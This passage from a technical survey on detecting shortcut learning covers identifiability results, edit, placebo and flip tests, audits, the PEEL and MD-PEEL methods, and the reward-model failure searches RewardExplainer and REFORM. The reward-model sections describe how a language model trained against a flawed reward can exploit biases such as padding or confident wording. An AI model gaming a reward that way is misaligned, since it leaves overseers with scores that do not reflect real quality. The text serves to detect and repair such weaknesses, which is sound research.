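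Adversarial training partly resembles Khani and Liang's example. Much of the remaining vulnerability to other attacks predated it, but the stronger reliance on backgrounds seems to reflect a real change in weights. Training against $\ell_2$ changes favors classifiers that spread weight over several cues, much as choosing the weights with the smallest sum of squares does. The mixed results on social stereotypes in language models fit none of these explanations neatly. One edit to a language model can alter several associations at once, whereas Alavi's model assumes that each edit affects a single shortcut.

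In the reward-model case, unlike the others, the harm comes from a second training process that searches for high-scoring answers. The length penalty itself does not change the reward for confident wording. Alavi's rule describes a fixed set of inputs, so it cannot be used to predict which answers the search will find.

### Why training data cannot identify the core feature

In the worked example, the core feature agrees with the label less often than either of the other two cues. A developer who knew only these agreement rates would have no reason to keep the core feature and remove the others.

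Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, prove that the problem is general. In their example, coloured digits belong to one of two classes. Shape agrees with the label 75% of the time and colour 85%. One possible history is that shape is the core feature and always agrees 75% of the time, while colour is a shortcut that agrees 80% of the time in half of the data and 90% in the other half. In the other history, colour always agrees 85% of the time, and shape is the shortcut, agreeing 80% of the time in one half and 70% in the other. Pooled together, the two histories produce exactly the same data:

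| | Shape agrees with label | Shape disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Colour agrees with label | 63.75% | 21.25% |
| Colour disagrees | 11.25% | 3.75% |

No method that sees only inputs and labels can be right in both histories. Lin and colleagues built both datasets and tested the trained networks on data where the shortcut agreed with the label only 10% of the time. Accuracy in percent was:

| Method | Shape is the core feature | Colour is the core feature |
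|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 14.5 | 80.1 |
| Nam and colleagues' biased helper | 21.2 | 74.2 |
| EIIL (inferred groups) | 67.2 | 17.8 |
| Invariant risk minimization | 66.4 | 84.7 |

EIIL appears to reduce bias well in the first column but fail badly in the second, because it relies on the assumption that whatever an early model learns is the shortcut. This assumption holds for colour in only one of the two datasets. Invariant risk minimization succeeds in both because it also receives a label identifying which half of the data each example came from, and is trained to find a predictor that is the best available in both halves.

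The extra information need not be a complete set of group labels. Lin and colleagues show that a recorded variable such as the time or place of collection can be enough if the shortcut's link to the label varies with it. An edit that a person knows preserves the label also works, because it supplies a judgement about the task that the data lack. Under the theorem, methods without such information can still succeed, but their success depends on an assumption about which cue is the shortcut, and that assumption can fail without any sign in the training data.

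### Whether the benchmarks exaggerate the problem

Most of the evidence for lost support comes from datasets in which researchers planted two or more shortcuts and made each agree with the label 90% or 95% of the time. Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Debiasing*, object that real biases are rarely like this. They measure a bias in two ways. Its *magnitude* is the divergence between the overall distribution of labels and the distribution among examples with a given cue,

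$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(y)\,\|\,P(y \mid \text{cue})\big),$$

and its *prevalence* is the share of examples that contain any cue whose magnitude is above a threshold.

At a threshold of 0.1, every example in the standard benchmarks contains a strongly biased cue, so the prevalence is 1. The prevalence is 0.08 in COCO, a collection of web photographs in which skateboards tend to appear with men, and 0.15 in COMPAS, a set of risk scores, which vary with race, for people convicted of crimes. With two equally common classes, a cue needs to agree with the label only about 71% of the time to pass this threshold.

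Kuang and colleagues also give a reason to expect the difference. Both values of a two-valued cue can be strongly predictive only if the cue and the class are about equally common, as benchmark designers arrange. A rare cue, such as a skateboard, can be highly informative when present, but its absence provides almost no information. Kuang and colleagues say this hurts methods that rely on a biased helper network, because those methods work well only when nearly every example contains a bias.

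The objection is a good reason not to treat the sizes of the benchmark effects as forecasts. Alavi's rule also supports this caution. A core feature that is right 95% of the time has a weight of 2.94, which is more than the combined weight of three shortcuts that are each right 70% of the time (2.54). In such data, no group fails before or after treatment. A shortcut that is absent from most inputs also gives little support, so removing it can't take much away.

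But weak shortcuts can add up. Eight independent cues that each agree with the label only 60% of the time have a combined weight of 3.24, enough to outweigh the same core feature when all eight are wrong. They would almost never all be wrong by chance, but someone who chose the inputs could make that happen. A shortcut's low prevalence is also little protection against such a person, as the carton watermark showed.

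## How to check for shortcuts that remain

To find the shortcuts that remain after a repair, a developer should keep the original classifier and run every check on both versions, as with the fences in the cow example. It makes sense to test suspected cues first, because those tests take less work and are easier to interpret than a search for unknown cues.

### Known cues in every combination

The first step is to list suspected cues. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* suggests looking for two kinds of misleading correlation. Some exist in the world, such as waterbirds appearing on water. Others come from data collection, such as a photographer's tag that happens to appear on pictures of only one class.

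The developer then measures accuracy for every combination of right and wrong cues, before and after the repair. Two cues give 4 flip groups, four give 16 and eight give 256. Measuring every group matters because summary figures can hide large changes. When Alavi treated four of eight planted shortcuts, accuracy on data like the training data fell only from 99.9% to 99.2%, and worst-group accuracy was 0% both times. But accuracy fell 42 points on the groups where only untreated shortcuts were wrong.

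Ordinary test data rarely contain every combination of cues. If eight independent cues each match the label 95% of the time, all eight fail to match it in about 4 inputs out of 100 billion. Alavi could test every group only because a program drew the shortcuts onto the pictures. A developer who can't do this can test each cue alone, then each untargeted cue together with the targeted one.

Small groups also make the results noisy. The UrbanCars test set in Alavi's rerun has 125 pictures for each combination of car, background and object. At 88% accuracy, the standard error for one combination is about 3 points, so a drop of that size could easily be due to chance. This check also cannot detect reliance on a cue missing from the list, however large the groups are.

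### Inputs without the core feature

A *partial-input test* removes the core feature and leaves everything else. On UrbanCars, the developer would paint over the car and keep the scene and the nearby object. If the classifier still beats guessing, it must be using something other than the car. This is one of the few simple tests that can expose an unlisted cue, because the developer doesn't need to know what the cue is.

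The test pictures have to have the same correlations as the training data. On a balanced set, where urban and country backgrounds are equally common for both kinds of car, a classifier that relied only on the background would score 50% and look harmless.

Gururangan and colleagues trained classifiers on only the hypotheses in SNLI. These classifiers reached 67% accuracy, which shows that the data contain shortcuts. To find out whether a particular classifier uses them, a developer has to feed the partial inputs to that classifier.

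Tests on partial inputs miss any cue that depends on the missing part. For example, removing the premise makes it impossible to test for reliance on word overlap between the premise and the hypothesis. These tests can also exaggerate a problem, because a background that decides the answer when the car is missing may have little effect when the car is present. A positive result is therefore a reason to run further tests on complete inputs.

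The reverse test replaces the core feature and keeps the surroundings. Alavi used it on the bird photographs with planted backgrounds and watermarks, pasting in a bird of the other class and counting how often the network's answer followed the bird. It did so 58.8% of the time after ordinary training and 97.0% after training with exact edits of both cues. Training on edits picked at random from a library raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 76.3%, but the answer followed the bird only 45.8% of the time. This was probably because the library included edits that swapped the bird and kept the old label.

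### Changing one cue at a time

The best-known early case of shortcut learning is Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to understand questions in human language. *Navigating Shortcuts* recounts that he could no longer answer them when he couldn't see the questioner's face. Hiding the face was an *edit test*, which changes one suspected cue, keeps the correct answer the same, and measures the effect.

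After an edit, a *flip test* counts how often a classifier's answer changes, and a *score test* measures how far its score moves. The score is the classifier's output for one class minus its output for the other. Score tests are more sensitive, as the worked example about lost support shows. When the core feature and both shortcuts are right, reversing either shortcut alone doesn't change the answer, so a flip test on such inputs detects neither shortcut. The score still drops by about 4.4 for one shortcut and 3.5 for the other, which is twice the shortcut's weight in each case.

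The eight-shortcut experiment had the same problem on a larger scale. Randomizing one shortcut changed at most 1.3% of the network's answers, because the other seven together outweighed it. A procedure based on flip tests found no shortcuts in three of five runs, one in another run, and all eight in the remaining run. The same procedure with score tests found all eight in every run, within two or three rounds of testing and retraining. Worst-group accuracy then reached 71.2%, about the same as the 68.6% reached when Alavi specified all eight shortcuts in advance.

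A developer who can see only the answers can improve a flip test by running it on inputs where other cues already point to the wrong answer, since fewer cues then counteract the edited one. Score tests detect even shortcuts too weak to change any answer, and treating those takes effort and may reduce accuracy. Retraining a network can also change the overall scale of its scores, so dividing each effect by the effect of swapping the core feature makes the network easier to compare before and after retraining.

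Edit tests and group accuracy can give conflicting results. In the UrbanCars rerun, JTT widened the object gap, yet the share of answers that changed when Alavi swapped the object fell from 18.0% to 13.7%. The gap concerns pictures where only the object is wrong, while the swap test covers all the pictures, including those with the wrong background, where the object had mattered most before the repair. Reporting only one result would make JTT look harmful or helpful, depending on which one.

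### Placebo edits

Almost any edit to an image changes the classifier's score a little, so the developer needs to know how much an irrelevant edit typically changes it. Alavi first compared edits to suspected cues with slight changes in brightness and blur, but these changes were too small for a fair comparison. Replacing a background alters most of the picture, which can shift the score even if the classifier doesn't rely on the type of background.

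The choice of test pictures made this worse. Alavi removed suspected cues from the pictures with the highest scores and added them to those with the lowest. An extreme score has little room to become more extreme, so any large edit tends to move it back towards the middle.

A better *placebo* makes the same kind of edit but keeps the cue. To test whether a land or water background matters, the placebo replaces a forest with another forest. To test a watermark, it moves the watermark to another part of the picture. On Waterbirds, changing the type of background lowered high scores by about 9 points, while swapping in another background of the same type lowered them by about 2.

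With only the brightness and blur comparisons, the test wrongly confirmed 14 of 64 placebo edits and 9 of 28 edits to cues that the repaired networks had been trained to ignore. Once a real edit also had to beat a placebo, both numbers fell to zero, and the test still confirmed all 34 real edits in the first round. Alavi added this rule after seeing the original results, so new data would be a fairer test of it. But the difference is large enough to leave little doubt that weak comparisons can produce false alarms, even on a classifier that no longer has the shortcut.

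### Edits that change the wrong thing

An edit test is valid only if the label is still correct after the edit. If an edit meant to change the background also changes the bird, a good classifier's score should shift a lot, and the developer will mistake that shift for evidence of a shortcut.

Faulty edits do more damage when they enter the training data. In the earlier test where 5% of the background edits also swapped the bird, worst-group accuracy fell from 93.4% to 63.4%, and the share of answers that followed a swapped bird fell from 90% to 18%. Faulty edits were more harmful when training included an extra term that rewards the model for giving the same answer to the original and edited pictures. With both cues treated and 10% of edits faulty, worst-group accuracy was 85.9% with that term and 96.9% without it.

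In an *audit*, a person or a trusted second model checks a random sample of edits. Alavi sampled 50 edits of each type and rejected a type if its share of bad edits could plausibly exceed 15%. When the library contained a deliberately bad type of edit that swapped the bird, all 50 sampled edits were bad, so the audit removed that type. Worst-group accuracy on the photographs with watermarks was 98.2% with the audit and 85.6% without it.

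That bad edit was easy to catch, though, and 50 is a small sample. If a share $\delta$ of edits is bad, the chance that 50 random ones are all good is $(1-\delta)^{50}$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$\delta = 1 - 0.05^{1/50} \approx 0.058 .$$

An audit that finds no bad edits among 50 is therefore still compatible with a 5% error rate, the same rate that lowered worst-group accuracy by 30 points. Under Alavi's 15% rule, even three bad edits out of 50 would pass. Ruling out an error rate above 1% requires checking about 300 edits and finding no bad ones. The stricter standard matters most when some shortcuts remain untreated, because the classifier can fall back on them. According to Alavi's theory, the tolerable error rate for the bird photographs is about 3% when only the background is treated and 21% when both cues are treated.

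Edits can also fail by changing too little. Alavi used image-generation software to replace backgrounds in Waterbirds, and 92.5% of the edits passed a model's check that they had been carried out. Separate detectors found the intended background in only 53% of those. None of the three editing methods could reliably add or remove a watermark. A failed edit leaves the score unchanged, so if half the edits fail, the measured effect of the shortcut is about half its true size. The audit should therefore confirm both that the cue changed and that the core feature didn't.

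Automatic checkers also need to be tested. Alavi trained a network to generate its own edits of cat and dog pictures, and used CLIP to check whether the animal was still recognizable. The network learned to cover 70% to 99% of the picture with stripes and green texture, yet 74% to 79% of the results passed the CLIP check. The check only compared "cat" with "dog", so a picture of neither can still score slightly above half for the correct label.

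### The steps combined

Alavi's procedure, PEEL (Propose–Edit–Evaluate–Learn), puts these checks in order and ends each round with a repair:

1. Propose candidate edits, such as replacing the background or removing a watermark.
2. Apply them to inputs held out from training, and discard any edit that an automatic checker judges to have changed the core feature.
3. Measure how far each kind of edit moves the score, and keep those that clearly beat the comparison edits.
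4. Audit a sample of each kind that is left.
5. Retrain the classifier on inputs with all the surviving edits, then start again with the new classifier, stopping when no new edit survives.

On the bird photographs, PEEL found the background and the watermark in the first round and nothing new in the second. On cat and dog pictures with four planted shortcuts, it found all four in every run. These results are strong but not very surprising, because the list of candidates included the right edits and Alavi could perform them exactly. PEEL tests whether suspected shortcuts are real, but it does not come up with the candidates.

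### Searching for cues that nobody listed

Patterns in a classifier's errors can suggest new shortcuts to check for. *Domino* (2022) represents each input as a vector from a model trained on both images and text, then looks for groups of similar inputs on which the classifier does badly. Because images and text share the same vector space, it can also describe each group in words. A description such as "birds on a beach" would suggest an edit to try. The method needs only the classifier's outputs, so it works on models available only through a paid interface.

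In the paper's own evaluation, *Domino* grouped errors better than earlier methods. It leaves two problems for later work: finding groups on which the classifier is only slightly worse, and testing whether the descriptions help people act. The first is a serious limitation here because a repaired classifier's remaining weaknesses may be slight or rare. A group of errors also doesn't prove there is a shortcut, since the pictures may be blurry or the birds small.

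**Hypotheses from mistakes.** MD-PEEL, Alavi's extension of PEEL, compares the classifier's failures with its successes. For each class, it collects up to 200 held-out pictures the classifier got wrong or nearly got wrong, and the 500 training pictures it got right with the highest scores. One model captions both sets, and another scores them for concepts such as "sea" or "forest". A language model turns the differences into hypotheses and drops those about the object itself. MD-PEEL then tests each remaining hypothesis by removing the suspected cue from high-scoring pictures and adding it to low-scoring ones.

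In Waterbirds, 93% of the troublesome landbird pictures had water backgrounds, while none of the high-scoring ones did. In every run, MD-PEEL confirmed the background as a shortcut on Waterbirds and confirmed both shortcuts on UrbanCars. When it could use exact edits, the classifiers it repaired were about as good as those from PEEL with a hand-written list. It also worked without labels, using low confidence and disagreement between two networks in place of known mistakes.

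It named the true shortcuts on 2 of 5 datasets under keyword rules that Alavi fixed in advance, or on 4 of 5 if plurals such as "watermarks" counted. The edit test did little to filter the hypotheses, since it rejected none of the 89 that could be tested in the first round. Many of them used the same edit. For example, "vegetation" and "a seaside setting" both led to a background swap, so both passed. That result supports the general claim that backgrounds matter more strongly than it supports either specific description.

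False alarms did more harm when software had to generate the edits. In one run on CelebA, where gender is the shortcut for hair colour, the surviving hypotheses were "beard" and a sports stadium. Retraining on edits based on these hypotheses gave a worst-group accuracy of 35.0%, compared with 43.5% for the same retraining without edits.

The method also needs held-out data that contains some failures. On one set of dog pictures, the classifier made at most five mistakes per class, because the held-out pictures came from the same locations as the training pictures. One surviving hypothesis was that the dog was running. If a shortcut matches the label in every available example, no list of mistakes can reveal it. The method can also miss cues, as it missed word overlap in the sentence-pair experiments.

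**Explanations of reward models.** *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to explain why a reward model scores one answer above another. The explainer proposes a behaviour, such as answering the question before giving context. A second language model then adds that behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one. The explanation passes if the lower score rises and the higher score falls. The paper uses these results to train the explainer to produce more explanations that pass.

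After this training, between 38% and 48% of explanations passed in both directions, depending on the models. The rate was 35% to 38% when GPT-4o was asked for explanations directly, and 19% to 23% for an older method that chooses from a fixed list of attributes. The training helped, but most explanations still failed. Some of the passes may also be due to chance, because two random changes in score would both go the expected way a quarter of the time. A placebo rewrite would show how much chance contributes.

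The rewrites can also change more than the behaviour they target. One prompt asked why cattle can fly. Adding "No—cattle cannot fly" to a confused answer raised its score from 0.3 to 3.0, which counted as evidence that the reward model scores direct answers higher. But the addition also made the answer clearer and more accurate, which a good reward model should reward.

Using 50 pairs of answers, He and colleagues identified six suspected biases in one reward model, among them padding, formal wording and precise-looking uncertainty ranges. They then trained the model to rank answers with these features below better ones. Its accuracy on a benchmark of known exploits rose from 70.2% to 78.7%, but the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%. On a second benchmark, of biases in judging, the targeted data raised accuracy from 69.0% to 74.5%, while ordinary data raised it only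 to 70.1%. The suspected biases were therefore probably real, although much of the gain on the first benchmark came from more training.

**Reward-guided search.** *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) describes REFORM, a method that searches for failures directly, without using explanations. It looks for good answers that the reward model scores low and bad answers that it scores high. To find the good answers, it uses a language model trained to give good answers. At each step, it picks a token that lowers the reward from the five most likely next tokens, with an adjustment meant to keep the text fluent. To find the bad answers, it uses a language model trained on reversed preferences and picks tokens that raise the reward. An answer counts as a failure if the reward model ranks it incorrectly against the other answer in its pair.

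REFORM found underrated good answers more often than random rewrites or rewrites based on listed attributes did. It was less thorough at finding overrated bad answers, which matter more when a language model trains against the reward. The search found more of them when it allowed ten or more tokens at each step, but the text became harder to read. The search can also raise false alarms when an answer that is supposed to be good is actually bad. Pathmanathan and Huang used Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 to check for this.

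They then generated new variants for 5% of the training pairs and retrained the reward model on the old data plus the failures. On average, the retrained model was more robust to padding, repetition and misspelling, but slightly less robust to capitalized words. Accuracy on ordinary pairs fell from 68.8% to 67.0% on one dataset (about nine of 512 pairs) and from 63.3% to 62.7% on another (about three of 512). Training the existing reward model further on the failures alone reduced accuracy to 51.5%, barely better than guessing.

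REFORM finds examples of failure but not the reasons for them, as Pathmanathan and Huang acknowledge. Developers can find the reasons with edit tests. If a good answer scores badly and contains both odd spelling and an apology, a developer can correct the spelling and remove the apology separately to see which change restores the score.

### Searching again after the repair

The failures found in a first search make a poor final test of the repaired classifier. It may have trained on them, and they reflect the original classifier's weaknesses, so they won't include examples of a weakness that appears only after the repair.

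Searching again after a repair can find a shortcut that the first search missed, as happened in one of Alavi's five MD-PEEL runs on the bird photographs with watermarks. The first search confirmed only the background, and treating it brought worst-group accuracy to 93.5%. A second search, using the repaired network's mistakes, confirmed the watermark. Treating both cues raised worst-group accuracy to 98.1%, and a third search found no other cues. The other four runs found both cues in the first search.

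Pathmanathan and Huang tested their retrained reward models on four fixed kinds of change, such as misspelling. A harder test would run REFORM against the retrained model to see whether REFORM still finds failures as easily. For a reward model, the new inputs should also include answers from a language model trained on the corrected scores.

The significance of a search that finds no failures depends on how its inputs were chosen. If a developer draws 1,000 inputs at random and finds no failures, the failure rate on inputs from that source is probably below 0.3% (the bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of inputs). This bound is useful for estimating ordinary performance, but it gives little protection against a person who chooses the inputs.

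A guided search has no such bound. Alavi reran the network that generates its own edits, this time with a checker that was always right about whether an edit had damaged the object. The network found no edit with a significant effect on Waterbirds or UrbanCars, even though a plain background swap changed 13% and 23% of the same classifiers' answers, respectively. Anyone who relied on that search would have missed a large and well-known shortcut. A simple safeguard is to run the search on the original classifier too. If it can't find the shortcut that prompted the repair, then finding nothing in the repaired classifier is very weak evidence that no shortcuts remain.

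### What a certificate can guarantee

Edit tests can also support a limited guarantee. Alavi's *certificate* applies to edits that don't change the correct label. After such an edit, a classifier can be wrong only if it was already wrong on the original input or the edit changed its answer. Its error rate on edited inputs is therefore at most its ordinary error rate plus the share of answers that the edit changes.

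Making this usable requires a margin for the limited number of test inputs and a correction for bad edits, which can make the measured share of changed answers too low. If the audit shows that at most 9% of edits are bad, the correction is to divide the measured share by 0.91. The result is an upper limit on error that holds with a chosen probability, such as 95%, for any mixture of original inputs and inputs with one of the tested edits.

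The limit held in all 200 simulated trials, but it can be loose. On the repaired bird classifier, it was between 7.8% and 8.9%, while the measured error was below 2%. The limit is valid only with fresh data and a fresh audit, because reusing examples that helped choose the edits or train the classifier makes the results look too good.

The certificate covers only the edits that the developer tested, and only when each is applied alone. In one simulation, reversing one shortcut gave an error rate of 33% and reversing another gave 28%, but reversing both together made every answer wrong. The certificate also does not cover any shortcut for which there is no edit.

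A biased checker can invalidate the guarantee even for tested edits. If the checker also relies on backgrounds and misclassifies a waterbird placed on land, it will discard the edits that would have revealed the classifier's reliance on them. When a simulated checker rejected 90% of the valid edits that changed the classifier's answer, the true error exceeded the certified limit in 98% of trials. The risk is realistic because CLIP, used as a classifier on the watermarked bird photographs, had a worst-group accuracy of only 73.6%.

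### Access required for each check

How a developer checks for remaining shortcuts often depends on what they can see of the model. The table includes three checks from earlier cases: auditing subgroups, probing hidden layers, and measuring the outputs of a language model trained on a corrected reward.

| Check | Access to the model | What else it needs | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All combinations of known cues | Answers | Test inputs for each combination | Unlisted cues |
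| Partial inputs | Answers | A way to remove the core feature | Cues that depend on the missing part |
| Flip test | Answers | Clean edits, placebos and an audit | Cues that others outvote |
| Score test | Scores | Clean edits, placebos and an audit | Unlisted cues |
| Grouping errors (*Domino*) | Outputs | Labelled inputs and an image–text model | Slight weaknesses |
| Hypotheses from mistakes (MD-PEEL) | Scores | Training data, held-out failures and editing tools | Cues that cause no held-out failures |
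| Reward explanations (*RewardExplainer*) | Scores | Pairs of answers and a rewriting model | Behaviours the explainer never proposes |
| Reward-guided search (REFORM) | Scores, including for unfinished answers | Language models that give good and bad answers | The reasons for a failure |
| Certificate | Answers | Fresh data and a fresh audit | Combined or untested edits |
| Subgroup audit | Answers | Recorded personal attributes | Unrecorded attributes |
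| Probe | Internal activations | Labels for the cue | Whether the model uses the cue |
| Outputs after optimization | Scores, plus a language model to train or select from | A trusted measure of quality | Features nobody measures |
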